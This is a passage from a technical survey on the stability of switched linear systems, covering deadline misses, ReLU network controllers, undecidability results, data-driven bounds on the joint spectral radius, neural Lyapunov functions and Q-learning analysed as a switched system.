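| Command after a miss | Late computation | Misses in a row tolerated | ρ at that number | ρ with one more miss |
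|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | stopped | any number | 0.998 | – |
| zero | continues, next one skipped | 17 | 0.993 | 1.002 |
| zero | continues, next one queued | 1 | 0.926 | 1.002 |
| previous | stopped | 2 | 0.938 | 1.074 |
| previous | continues, next one skipped | 1 | 0.969 | 1.107 |
| previous | continues, next one queued | 0 | – | 1.424 |

Here ρ measures growth per block, not per sampling period. The upper and lower bounds agreed to six decimal places in every case, so the verdicts are clear.

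For a second system, which is unstable without control, the bounds were sometimes too far apart to decide stability. When the actuator kept its previous command and the processor stopped late computations, the loop was stable with up to five misses in a row and unstable with eight. For six misses, the bounds on ρ were 0.891 and 1.005, which lie on either side of 1. Maggio and colleagues also found loops that were stable when a pattern of n misses and one met deadline repeated forever, but unstable when runs of different lengths were mixed, so testing only the longest run can fail to detect an instability.

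Vreman and colleagues extend the method to rules such as "at most one miss in any three periods", which they write as automata. They prove that tightening a rule never raises the growth rate, so a proof of stability for one rule also covers every stricter rule. For an industrial process with a sampling period of half a second, the JSR Toolbox gave upper bounds above 1 and lower bounds below 1 in every case, so it could not determine whether the system was stable. For at most one miss in three periods, sum-of-squares polynomials gave upper bounds between 0.971 and 0.995, which proves stability for all four ways of handling a miss considered in the study.

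With two misses in six periods, the standard sum-of-squares program ran out of memory for two of the four loops. A version that exploits the many zeros in the enlarged matrices still proved one of these two stable, with a bound of 0.991. *SparseJSR* (2020) introduced this version and applied it to randomly generated control loops with 20 to 110 state variables and up to four misses in a row.

A control loop that is stable under every allowed pattern of deadline misses can still perform poorly for a while. In *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems Subject to Bursts of Deadline Misses*, Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) therefore also measure how well a loop performs while it recovers from a burst of misses.

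## Controllers whose state selects the mode, including ReLU networks

In many controllers, the state itself determines the mode. For example, a supervisor may hand a vehicle over to a backup controller when it drifts too far from the centre of its lane. A neural network controller can behave like a switched system with very many modes, because it follows a different linear formula in each region of the state space. Stability is undecidable for several classes of these systems, even though each starting state leads to only one trajectory, unlike under arbitrary switching.

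### One rule for each pattern of active units

A ReLU unit computes max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias. The unit is active if z is positive. If we fix which units in a network are active, every active unit passes on z and every other unit passes on zero, so the network computes an affine formula, u = Kx + k. A plant x(t+1) = F x(t) + G u(t) then follows the rule

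x(t+1) = (F + GK) x(t) + Gk

wherever that pattern of active units occurs. Linear inequalities describe each of these regions. A system with finitely many affine rules on regions of this kind is called piecewise affine.

The plant of the running pair multiplies both coordinates by a when left alone. Suppose a network with two units adds a·max(x2, 0) to the first coordinate and a·max(x1, 0) to the second. The four patterns give four modes:

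| Region | Active units | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0 | none | a·[1 0; 0 1] |
| x1 ≤ 0 and x2 > 0 | the unit that reads x2 | a·M1 |
| x1 > 0 and x2 ≤ 0 | the unit that reads x1 | a·M2 |
| x1 > 0 and x2 > 0 | both | a·[1 1; 1 1] |

The last mode has spectral radius 2a, and it keeps positive states positive. The loop is therefore unstable when a is 0.5 or more, even though the other three modes are stable for every a below 1.

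A network with m units has at most 2^m patterns. Usually many of them never occur, but the number that do can still grow exponentially. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses two ReLU units to build the saturation function sat(z), which replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below −1 with −1:

sat(z) = max(z + 1, 0) − max(z − 1, 0) − 1.

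Applying this to n independent weighted sums of the state takes 2n units. Each sum can be below −1, between −1 and 1, or above 1, so the network has 3^n affine pieces. A network with 40 units has n = 20 and about 3.5 billion pieces.

A supervisor that switches controllers at a boundary has the same form. It checks conditions such as "x1 is at least 1" to choose which affine rule applies. *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2000) defines piecewise affine systems this way, with one rule for each of the 2^m patterns of outcomes of m linear tests. Unlike a ReLU network, whose output is continuous, a supervisor can make the next state jump when the current state crosses a boundary.

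### When it is safe to treat the choice as arbitrary

If all the rules are linear, with no constant terms, every trajectory of the state-selected system is also a trajectory under arbitrary switching, with the switching signal given by the state. So if ρ is below 1, the state-selected system is stable wherever the boundaries lie.

This argument can fail when the pieces have constant terms. For example, suppose a rule halves x when x is below 1, and otherwise halves x and adds 1. Both pieces have slope 0.5, but a state that starts at 2 stays there.

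This cannot happen if the loop is continuous and maps zero to zero. To see why, draw the line segment from zero to the current state x. It crosses finitely many regions, and a share θ_i of its length lies in region i. Along that part, the next state changes by θ_i·A_i x, where A_i is the matrix of the region's rule. Adding up these changes gives

x(t+1) = (θ_1 A_1 + θ_2 A_2 + ...) x(t).

Each step therefore applies a convex combination of the matrices, and adding such combinations to the set does not change ρ. So a ReLU loop that maps zero to zero is stable whenever the matrices of its affine pieces, ignoring the constant terms, have ρ below 1.

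The converse is false. For example, the plant x(t+1) = −0.4 x(t) + u(t) with the one-unit network u = −1.6·max(x, 0) forms a loop that multiplies positive states by −2 and negative states by −0.4. Under arbitrary switching ρ is 2, because the factor −2 could apply at every step. But in the actual loop the state changes sign at every step, so the two factors alternate and the state is multiplied by 0.8 every two steps.

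In *Nonlinear Joint Spectral Radius* (2025), Deidda, Guglielmi and Tudisco treat each whole layer of a network as a mode, which avoids splitting the network into patterns. They define a joint spectral radius for nonlinear maps of nonnegative vectors. If the maps are subhomogeneous, which means among other things that doubling the input at most doubles the output, the system is stable under arbitrary switching between them exactly when this radius is below 1. ReLU layers with nonnegative weights and biases are subhomogeneous. But if their inputs are also nonnegative, no weighted sum is negative, so each layer is a single affine map and the difficulty with patterns does not arise.

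### The running pair with a rule based on signs

At a = 0.65, the running pair has ρ = 1.052, so it is unstable under arbitrary switching. But if the system uses 0.65·M1 when x1·x2 ≥ 0 and 0.65·M2 otherwise, every trajectory converges to zero.

If x1 and x2 do not have opposite signs, M1 replaces x1 with x1 + x2 and leaves x2 unchanged. The new coordinates don't have opposite signs either, so M1 acts at every later step. After t steps the state is 0.65^t·(x1 + t·x2, x2), which tends to zero.

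If x1 and x2 have opposite signs, M2 acts. Apart from the scale, it leaves x1 unchanged and adds x1 to x2, so the second coordinate after k steps is x2 + k·x1. This coordinate moves towards zero by |x1| at each step and reaches or passes it after |x2|/|x1| steps, rounded up. M1 acts at every step after that. For example, starting from (1, −2.5), M2 acts three times and takes the state to (0.275, 0.137), after which only M1 acts.

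Every trajectory therefore switches at most once. The same calculation shows that after t steps the larger coordinate, in absolute value, is at most (1 + t)·0.65^t times its initial value. This factor peaks at 1.3 after one step and is below 0.004 after 20. The argument works for every a below 1, whereas stability under arbitrary switching requires a below 0.618.

The result depends on the boundary as well as the modes. Suppose the system instead uses M1 when |x2| is at least |x1|, and M2 otherwise. From the state (1.618, 1), it alternates between the modes forever, and at a = 0.65 the state grows by a factor of 1.052 at every step, which is exactly the worst case under arbitrary switching.

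### One plane can generate every repeating signal

Blondel and Tsitsiklis show that state-selected switching can be as hard to analyse as arbitrary switching, even with two linear modes and one boundary. They take any two matrices A₊ and A₋ that act on a state z, and add two numbers, v and y, to the state:

- if y ≥ 0, then v becomes v/4, y becomes y/2 − v/4, and z becomes A₊z;
- if y < 0, then v becomes v/4, y becomes y/2 + v/4, and z becomes A₋z.

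The boundary is the plane y = 0. Suppose the system starts with v = 1 and y between −1 and 1, and let b = (1 + y/v)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. The first binary digit of b is 1 when b ≥ 1/2, that is, when y ≥ 0. One step of the system doubles b and subtracts 1 if that digit was 1, which moves the next digit into first place. The digits of the initial b therefore determine the whole switching signal. For example, b = 2/3 is 0.101010... in binary, so starting with v = 1 and y = 1/3 makes the modes alternate forever. If the two matrices are 0.65·M1 and 0.65·M2, this alternation makes z diverge for a suitable starting value, although v and y tend to zero.

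A few signals are missing, because a number such as 1/2 has two binary expansions and the system follows only one of them. But every finite sequence of modes occurs, and so does every repeating signal. These are enough to detect unbounded products, because the matrices in the proof that boundedness is undecidable either have bounded products or have a repeating pattern that grows exponentially. An algorithm that decided whether all trajectories of such a two-region system are bounded would therefore also decide whether the products of these matrices are bounded, which no algorithm can do.

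The added numbers v and y always tend to zero, so all trajectories converge to zero exactly when the pair {A₊, A₋} has ρ below 1. Deciding convergence for two-region systems is therefore at least as hard as the strict question, and is undecidable if the strict question is. Blondel and Tsitsiklis had shown in their earlier article on hybrid systems that deciding this convergence is NP-hard.

This construction depends on exact real numbers, because one initial value stores an infinite sequence of instructions. Since v shrinks by a factor of four at each step, a tiny persistent disturbance to y would soon exceed v. If the disturbance can push y to either side of the boundary, it determines the mode, and the switching is again arbitrary.

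### Deciding whether a piecewise affine system is stable

A nonlinear system is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory tends to zero and trajectories that start close enough to zero stay close to it. The first condition does not imply the second. Blondel and colleagues give the example of a rule that doubles x between 0 and 1/2 and sends every x above 1/2 to zero. Every trajectory reaches zero, but one that starts at 0.001 first climbs to 0.512.

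No algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for piecewise affine maps of the plane that may be discontinuous at the boundaries between pieces. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are computers whose instructions raise or lower a counter by 1 or test whether it is zero. A number from 0 up to 1/2 represents a counter value of 0, one from 1/2 up to 3/4 represents 1, one from 3/4 up to 7/8 represents 2, and so on. Raising a counter by 1 halves the number's distance to 1, and lowering it doubles that distance, so both operations are affine. Each coordinate stores one counter, and the whole-number part of the first coordinate also stores the machine's current instruction. The map sends every point that represents a halted machine to the origin.

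Stability depends on every starting state, including those that represent configurations the machine would never reach in a normal run. Blondel and colleagues therefore modify the machine so that it keeps restarting the original computation, each time with a higher limit on the number of steps. If the original computation halts, some restart will allow enough steps to finish it, whatever state the machine started in. Otherwise, the machine restarts forever. The resulting map is therefore stable exactly when the original computation halts.

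Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, extend this to continuous maps, where neighbouring rules must agree along their shared boundary. Their results on global asymptotic stability, combined with those of the other paper, left two cases open:

| Piecewise affine maps | 1 state variable | 2 state variables | 3 state variables |
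|---|---|---|---|
| jumps allowed | open | undecidable | undecidable |
| continuous | decidable | open | undecidable |

For continuous maps of one variable that send zero to zero, the test for stability is whether every positive x is larger than both of the next two states and every negative x is smaller than both. The one-unit ReLU loop above passes because it sends a positive x to −2x and then to 0.8x, and a negative x to −0.4x and then to 0.8x.

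The same paper proves that stability is undecidable for saturated linear systems, x(t+1) = sat(D x(t)), where D is a square matrix and sat acts on each coordinate separately. The proof combines several layers of saturated functions into one matrix whose blocks pass each layer's output to the next. The number of state variables therefore grows with the computation, and the paper leaves open whether stability is undecidable for some fixed number of them.

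Near zero, no coordinate saturates, so the system follows the linear rule x(t+1) = D x(t). Checking stability there does not settle whether the whole system is stable. The problem remains undecidable even if some power of D is zero, so every trajectory that starts close enough to zero reaches it in at most n steps. If D is symmetric, however, the whole system is stable exactly when D is. The proof uses the Euclidean norm, as it does for symmetric modes under arbitrary switching, and works because saturation never makes a vector longer.

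If a saturated system is stable, a search can prove it. The search first checks that D is stable, then computes the image of the cube of states with all coordinates between −1 and 1 after 1, 2, 3 and more steps. It stops when the image lies strictly inside the cube, because no coordinate can saturate after that.

No corresponding search can recognise every unstable saturated system, because running both searches side by side would decide stability. Blondel and colleagues show that some unstable saturated systems have no repeating trajectory except the one that stays at zero, so a search for repeating trajectories would miss them. Long simulations cannot settle the question either, because for any computable function g, there are saturated systems with n state variables in which every trajectory eventually reaches zero but some trajectories take more than g(n) steps.

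### ReLU networks and predictive controllers

Two ReLU units can compute sat(z), so the undecidability of stability for saturated systems carries over to neural network controllers. Korda proves that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for systems of the form x(t+1) = A x(t) + B ψ(x(t)), in which a ReLU network ψ controls a linear plant and all matrices, weights and biases are rational. Therefore, no algorithm can calculate in advance how large his type of stability certificate may need to be.

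The proof uses a plant with A = 0 and B equal to the identity, so the next state is the network's output. The same difficulty arises for any plant with as many independent inputs as state variables. The network can then cancel the plant's own motion and impose any saturated system, because ReLU units can also reproduce linear functions, using z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0).

The problem remains undecidable for loops with only three state variables if the network can be arbitrarily large. This follows from Blondel and colleagues' proof for continuous maps, which uses three-dimensional maps built from layers of saturated linear functions. Replacing each saturation with two ReLU units turns these maps into ReLU networks.

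Model predictive control is common in the process industry. At each step, the controller computes the inputs over a number of future steps, called the horizon, that minimize a cost while respecting certain limits. It applies the first input, then repeats the calculation at the next step. If the plant is linear, the cost quadratic and the limits linear, this also gives a piecewise affine loop, which is continuous.

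This does not by itself make stability undecidable, because predictive controllers produce only some piecewise affine loops, and a smaller class can be easier to analyse. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, closes this gap by building predictive controllers that reproduce saturated systems exactly. One construction uses the plant x(t+1) = 2D x(t) + u(t). The controller looks one step ahead and minimises |u(t)|² + |x(t+1)|², while keeping every coordinate of x(t+1) between −1 and 1. If z is the next state, then u = z − 2Dx, and the cost is

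|z − 2Dx|² + |z|² = 2|z − Dx|² + 2|Dx|².

The last term does not depend on z, so the best z is the allowed point closest to Dx. That point is sat(Dx).

Löfberg gives similar constructions with limits only on the inputs, including limits that the controller can exceed for a penalty. Another construction has three state variables and six inputs and reproduces any rational continuous piecewise affine map of three variables that sends zero to zero. Only the number of limits and their coefficients depend on the map. In all of these cases, the horizon is one step and the optimisation has exactly one solution for every state.

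The theorem does not affect common designs that guarantee stability by adding a suitable final constraint and final cost to each plan. Without limits on states or inputs, the loop is linear, and checking its eigenvalues is enough to decide stability. Löfberg leaves open whether stability is still undecidable for plants with a few state variables and a single input.

### Systems without boundaries

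Two papers from autumn 2026 show that stability can be undecidable even for systems with no boundaries between regions. Their results concern continuous-time systems dx/dt = F(x), where F consists of polynomials with rational coefficients and is homogeneous (all its terms have the same degree). In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide stability for polynomial systems, and later conjectured that none exists.

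Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proves this for Lyapunov stability, which requires trajectories that start close enough to zero to stay close but does not require them to converge. The theorem holds for homogeneous systems of some fixed odd degree in some fixed dimension, and the smallest dimension for which he proves it is five. He also shows that the question is decidable for homogeneous systems with two state variables. The undecidability proof again restarts a computation with ever higher limits on the number of steps.

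Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, prove undecidability for every odd degree from 3 upwards, in all sufficiently large dimensions. The question is decidable for homogeneous systems of degree 1 or even degree. As with saturated systems, a search can confirm every stable case. Both papers include computer-checked proofs of their main theorems.

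These theorems are not directly about networks or supervisors, but they show that smoothing out a controller's boundaries does not necessarily make stability decidable.

### Reaching an unsafe state

Safety often depends on whether a system can ever enter a forbidden region, such as the area outside a car's lane. The reachability problem is to decide whether some trajectory from a given set of starting states ever enters a given target set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that this problem is undecidable for ReLU controllers, even when the plant just sets the next state to the network's output.

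Their networks also simulate two-counter machines. The three inputs are the number of the current instruction and the values of the two counters, and the three outputs are the same numbers one step later. One part of the network determines which instruction applies. For example, if the current instruction number p and a given line number l are whole numbers, the formula

max(1 − max(p − l, 0) − max(l − p, 0), 0)

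gives 1 when p = l and 0 otherwise. The machine starts from a fixed state, and the target is the number of its stop instruction. Reachability is therefore undecidable even for networks with six hidden layers, whole-number weights, three inputs and outputs, and a single starting state. A single hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs can grow.

The problem is undecidable because the number of steps is unlimited. For one pass through a ReLU network, Schilling and Zimmermann cite a proof that reachability is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the starting and target sets. If the plant is linear, one larger ReLU network can represent a fixed number of steps, so reachability within that number of steps is decidable, though possibly slow to compute.

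Running the system from a single starting state will eventually reveal any collision, but it cannot prove that none will occur. Schilling and Zimmermann show that a search can also find every target reachable from a set of starting states, if the plant belongs to a class that includes linear rules with several modes. For these systems, a search can therefore confirm every unsafe case, but not every safe one. For saturated systems, by contrast, a search can confirm stability but not every case of instability.

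### The comparison with arbitrary switching

No one has shown that the strict question is undecidable for arbitrary switching between linear modes. For ReLU loops, however, no method can recognise every unstable case, so none can decide stability in every case.

Ignoring how the state selects the mode can replace an undecidable problem with one that the two-sided search solves whenever ρ is not exactly 1. This approach applies to supervisors that switch between linear rules and to ReLU loops that map zero to zero. The actual system is stable if ρ is below 1, but the test is inconclusive if ρ is above 1. For example, at a = 0.65 the running pair converges under one state-based rule and diverges under another. A large network may also have too many affine pieces to list, so the calculation can be impractical even when ρ is well below 1.

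## Certificates obtained from data or from trained networks

The methods described so far start from known matrices and produce a norm, polynomial or polytope that anyone can check. If the modes are unknown, an engineer can still compute an upper bound on ρ from observed states, but the bound holds only with a stated confidence. Engineers can also train a neural network to act as the Lyapunov function when the modes are known. This can give a full proof, but only after a separate check has covered every state.

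### From observed steps to a bound on ρ

Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, introduced the basic method for unknown modes. The user knows the number of state variables n and the number of modes m, and can observe states, but does not see the matrices or which mode acts. The method has four steps:

1. Draw N states x at random from the unit sphere and record the next state y for each. At each draw, every mode is equally likely to act.
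2. Find the smallest number γ* for which some positive-definite matrix P satisfies yᵀPy ≤ (γ*)²·xᵀPx for all recorded pairs. This is the quadratic fit used for known modes, with observed pairs in place of matrices. If several P are possible, choose one whose ellipsoid is as round as possible.
3. Bound the probability ε that a new random pair would violate the inequality.
4. Divide γ* by a factor δ below 1 to allow for these violations.

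The result is the bound ρ ≤ γ*/δ. (The exact theorem multiplies it by 1 + η, where η > 0 can be as small as one likes.)

For step 3, let d = n(n+1)/2, the number of free entries in P. With confidence c, the probability of a violation is at most the ε that solves

Σ C(N, j)·ε^j·(1 − ε)^(N−j) = 1 − c, summed over j from 0 to d.

The left side is the chance that an event of probability ε happens at most d times in N draws. The number d appears because a small subset of the recorded pairs determines P, and the size of that subset is limited by the number of free entries in P.

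Step 4 is necessary because a function can decrease almost everywhere even when the system is unstable. Kenanian and colleagues illustrate this with a diagonal matrix. If its entries are 0.14 and 1.01, it shortens vectors in about 91% of directions in the plane, yet almost every trajectory diverges along the second axis.

Because the modes are linear, a bound on how much they stretch most directions also gives a weaker bound for the missed directions. Each mode has probability 1/m, so the violating states cover at most a share mε of the sphere. Changing coordinates to turn the ellipsoid of P into a sphere can enlarge this share by a factor of up to κ = √(det P/λⁿ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of P. On the rest of the sphere, no mode stretches a vector by more than a factor of γ*. Linear maps preserve weighted averages, so each mode also maps every point in the convex hull of these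 remaining directions to a vector of length at most γ*. That hull contains a ball of radius δ, so no mode can stretch any vector by more than a factor of γ*/δ.

The worst case is two opposite caps missing from the sphere, which gives

δ = √(1 − I⁻¹(mεκ; (n−1)/2, 1/2)),

where I⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularized incomplete beta function, a standard function that gives the area of such caps. In the plane this simplifies to δ = cos(π·mεκ/2). For the diagonal matrix above, the missed directions lie within 8.15 degrees of the second axis, so δ is 0.990. With γ* = 1, the bound is 1.010, which matches the true growth rate.

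The same data also give a lower bound that needs no confidence level, ρ ≥ γ*/√n. If the true ρ were smaller, some quadratic function would have fitted the pairs better. Recording l successive steps instead of one tightens this lower bound, but the upper bound then has to cover m^l products, which requires many more samples.

### What the confidence refers to

A confidence of 95% means that if the experiment were repeated many times on the same system with fresh samples, at least 95% of the runs would give a correct upper bound on ρ. It does not mean that 95% of trajectories converge, because a correct bound below 1 guarantees that every trajectory converges under every switching signal, including signals that random switching would almost never produce.

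Kenanian and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random systems with two to seven state variables and two to six modes. At a confidence level of 95%, the bound was correct for 9,921 of them. It holds more often than the confidence level requires because the method assumes the worst possible arrangement of the missed directions.

The guarantee applies to a sample size chosen in advance. An engineer who keeps adding data until the bound drops below 1 has many chances to get a false bound, and would have to divide the 5% failure probability among all the attempts to keep the guarantee.

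The method also depends on how often each mode appears in the data. The modes need not be equally likely, but the user must know a lower bound on each mode's probability, which replaces 1/m in the formula. For the running pair at a = 0.6, if the fitted ellipse is a circle, 99 samples are enough to prove stability when both controllers are equally likely to act. If the backup controller acts in only one sample in a thousand, the number rises to about 50,000, and if it never acts during data collection, no number of samples is enough.

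### How the sample size grows

Suppose that a system has two modes, the fit gives γ* = 0.9, and P is the identity, so that κ = 1. The bound is below 1 only if δ is above 0.9. The formula then requires the following sample sizes at 95% confidence:

| State variables | Free entries in P | Largest share of the sphere that may be missed | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 29% | 52 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.7% | 900 |
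| 6 | 21 | 0.58% | 10,500 |
| 8 | 36 | 0.094% | 101,000 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.016% | 860,000 |

Adding two state variables multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly ten, mainly because caps of a given height cover a rapidly shrinking share of the sphere as the dimension grows. The number of modes has a milder effect, with ten modes requiring about five times as many samples as two.

Real fits need more data because the ellipsoid is rarely round. In a test by Kenanian and colleagues with four state variables, six modes and ρ ≈ 0.918, the upper bound first fell below 1 at 5,820 samples, whereas the formula gives about 3,650 for κ = 1 and γ* = 0.918. In another test, a controller sent its commands over a shared wireless channel. The system had two state variables and four modes, and about 500 samples were enough.

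Later work extended the method to other certificates and other kinds of switching. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (Rubbens, Wang and Jungers, 2021) replaces the quadratic function with sum-of-squares polynomials. *Black-box stability analysis of hybrid systems with sample-based multiple Lyapunov functions* (Banse, Wang and Jungers, 2022) bounds the constrained joint spectral radius of an unknown system whose switching follows an automaton.

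### Choosing where to sample, and coping with noise

A long, thin ellipsoid makes κ large, which weakens the bound. In *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme*, Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2025) reduce κ by choosing where to sample. They use early data to find coordinates in which the ellipsoid is nearly round, then sample uniformly in those coordinates. The method works only if the experimenter can set the starting states.

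They tested the idea on a network of agents that try to reach agreement while the links between them change. Whether they succeed is a stability question with five state variables and three modes. The numbers of samples needed at 95% confidence were:

| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| uniform sampling | 5,400 |
| coordinates found by stochastic gradient descent | 2,200 |
| earlier method with a single change of coordinates | 1,600 |
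| heuristic that reuses all earlier samples to choose coordinates | 600 |

No proof shows that the heuristic finds the best coordinates. Its final bound is still valid at the stated confidence, because the method computes the bound from samples it draws after fixing the coordinates.

All these methods assume exact measurements. Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2026), in *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control*, allow for noise and compare two strategies. The direct strategy fits a quadratic function to the measurements, as above. The indirect strategy uses half of the data to estimate the matrices and the other half to measure how often the estimated model makes a large error. It then finds a quadratic function for the model and adds a margin for the errors and the noise. In their main test, this margin adds at most 0.02 to the model's growth rate. That figure does not include a correction for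 missed directions like the one above.

Kenanian and colleagues avoided estimating the matrices, partly because doing so is NP-hard for switched systems. But the indirect strategy does not need a perfect estimate. If a heuristic finds a poor model, the errors on the second half of the data are large, and the bound is weaker but still valid.

On the same agreement problem with small Gaussian noise, the indirect strategy needed about 800 samples and the direct strategy about 2,200. These counts are not comparable with the table above, because the 2026 tests allow only much rounder ellipsoids. When one measurement in 250 had noise a thousand times larger, the indirect strategy could still prove stability, because its estimation step discards the points that fit worst. The direct strategy failed, because a single bad measurement can force γ* above 1. This comparison covers one small system, and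 Vuille and colleagues suggest that more robust versions of the direct strategy might narrow the gap.

### Training a network to act as a Lyapunov function

When the modes are known, sampling is optional and is done for speed. A ReLU network without biases computes a piecewise linear function V with V(cx) = c·V(x) for every c > 0. If V is positive except at zero and V(Ax) ≤ γ·V(x) for every mode A and every x, then ρ ≤ γ. Debauche, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions*, train such networks by minimising the largest value of V(Ax)/V(x) over the modes and a finite set of sample points.

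For a pair of 2×2 matrices with ρ = 8.6881, the best quadratic function gives an upper bound of 9.5868, and sum-of-squares polynomials of degree 4 give 8.7203. A network with one hidden layer of ten units, trained on 500 points, gave 8.6910. This is the largest ratio at the sample points only, and the ratio may be higher between them, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound. A deeper network trained on 100 points gave 8.5788, which cannot be an upper bound because it is below ρ.

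This problem was worse in eight dimensions. Debauche and colleagues tested an eight-mode version of the Ando-Shih pair, for which ρ = 1. With 500 sample points, networks with 15 or 30 units gave values below 1 from every random starting point, as did about half of those with 10 units. Anyone who took these values as upper bounds would have declared an unstable system stable. Penalising large weights and adding sample points during training reduced the problem.

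Debauche and colleagues do not check their networks formally, but they show how to turn one into a valid norm. They rescale each sample point x to x/V(x) and use the convex hull of the rescaled points as the unit ball. For the deeper network above, this raised the value from 8.5788 to 9.4157. The new value is a true upper bound, but it is only slightly better than the bound from a quadratic function, which took 0.28 seconds to compute.

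### Training, checking and adding counterexamples

A checker can determine whether the inequality also holds between the sample points. If it finds a state where the inequality fails, that state is added to the training set and training resumes. Abate and Edwards, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had earlier helped to build Fossil, a software tool that works this way.

We can follow the loop by hand for the running pair at a = 0.6. The loop starts with V(x) = |x1| + |x2|, which takes four ReLU units, and a single training point, (1, −1). Both modes multiply V by 0.3 at this point, so V fits the training data well. The checker then finds the point (0, 1), which the first mode sends to (0.6, 0.6), raising V from 1 to 1.2.

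Suppose that training now adds two units and produces V(x) = |x1| + |x2| + |x1 − x2|. At (0, 1) this function falls from 2 to 1.2. The checker finds a new counterexample at (1, 1), which the first mode sends to (1.2, 0.6), and V rises from 2 to 2.4. With both counterexamples in the training set, the best weight for the last term is √5 − 2, or about 0.236:

V(x) = |x1| + |x2| + 0.236·|x1 − x2|.

This time the check succeeds. The lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2 cut the plane into eight cones. Inside each cone, both V(x) and its value after the first mode acts are linear, so it is enough to check the edges, where the largest ratio is 0.971. Swapping the coordinates swaps the two modes and leaves V unchanged, so the same bound holds for the second mode. The network therefore gives the bound ρ ≤ 0.971, which is the exact value. The proof needs no confidence level and doesn't depend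 on how training found the weights.

Checking takes much more computation in higher dimensions. For one hidden layer of k units, the checker has to consider up to 2k hyperplanes for each mode, which divide the space into cones. In the plane, ten units give at most 40 cones. In eight dimensions, 15 units can give 4.4 million and 30 units about 780 million. A good solver can rule out many cones at once, but questions about a single pass through a ReLU network are NP-complete in general.

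If training fails, the stability question stays open, because the system may be unstable or the network may be too small or badly trained. The running pair at a = 0.65 is unstable, so no weights can work, but proving the instability requires an unstable product. Ahmadi and Jungers proved that no fixed number of linear pieces is enough for every stable system, so no single network size is enough either.

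Debauche and colleagues give an upper bound on the network size needed for a chosen accuracy, but it is far too large to be useful. Their bound relies on a theorem that a function with p linear pieces can be represented by a network whose width is of the order of p^(2n²+3n+1). For the six-piece function above, that width is about 470 billion units, although six are enough.

*Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses several trained Lyapunov functions instead of one for systems whose state selects the mode. This can remove the need to prove stability under arbitrary switching.

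### Q-learning as a switched system

In the cases above, learning is finished before anyone uses the certificate, but the joint spectral radius can also describe the learning process itself. Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to act from rewards, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The entry estimates the total future reward after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards discounted by a factor g < 1 per step. After each experience, the algorithm moves the corresponding entry a fraction α of the way towards the reward it received plus g times the highest entry for the next situation.

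Lee (2026), in *Switching Theory for Q-Learning*, treats the errors in this table as the state of a switched system. The difficulty is the maximum over actions, which is not linear. But the error in the maximum always lies between the smallest and the largest error of the individual entries, so it is a weighted average of them. On average over the random experiences, the whole list of errors is therefore multiplied by a matrix of the form

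I − αD + αg·DTΠ,

where D contains the probability of sampling each table entry, T contains the probabilities of moving to each next situation, and Π contains the weights. Each mode corresponds to a policy, a rule that assigns one action to every situation. Other weights give convex combinations of these modes, which do not change ρ.

Lee assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that α is fixed between 0 and 1, and that every entry has a positive probability of being sampled. The samples can be independent, or they can come from one long run if the influence of its starting point fades quickly enough. All the modes then have nonnegative entries, and each row sums to at most 1 − αp(1 − g), where p is the smallest sampling probability, so ρ is always below 1.

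In this family, ρ also equals the largest spectral radius of a single mode, unlike in the running pair. A policy sets the action in each situation separately, so one policy can combine the choices that slow learning most, and switching between policies cannot slow it further. With 100 situations and four actions there are about 10^60 policies, but bisection with a linear program in 500 variables finds ρ to any chosen accuracy. This calculation requires the transition probabilities, which are usually not available to a learning algorithm.

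In an example with two situations, two actions, α = 0.9 and g = 0.9, the row sums give a bound of 0.991, and the exact ρ is 0.986. The average error halves every 77 updates at the first rate and every 50 at the second. Because α stays fixed, random variation keeps disturbing the table, and Lee's bound on the expected error levels off at a value proportional to √α instead of falling to zero. Convergence of the estimates in the table also does not imply that a machine controlled by the learned policy is stable.

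### Features and target copies

Large problems have too many situations for a table, so Q-learning often estimates each entry as a weighted sum of a few features and learns the weights. The modes can then have negative entries, and ρ may be 1 or more. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, therefore assume that ρ is below 1. They also assume that no feature is a weighted sum of the others and that every pair of situation and action is sampled with positive probability. They prove that the average update then has exactly one fixed point and converges to it exponentially.

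The condition on ρ is sufficient but not necessary. In one of their examples, a single weight is multiplied by 0.397 when it is positive and by −1.304 when it is negative. Under arbitrary switching, ρ is 1.304, so the condition fails. But learning always converges, because a negative weight becomes positive after one update and then shrinks at every later one. As with the one-unit ReLU loop, the expanding mode cannot act twice in a row.

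Many programs stabilise Q-learning by computing the targets from an older copy of the weights, which they refresh at regular intervals. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analyses this method for linear features. As the interval grows, the method approaches projected value iteration, which fits the weights completely to one set of targets before computing the next. If the modes of projected value iteration have ρ below 1 and the step size lies in a suitable range, the method converges to the exact fixed point for every sufficiently long interval. The theorem applies to averaged updates without random variation, not to deep networks.

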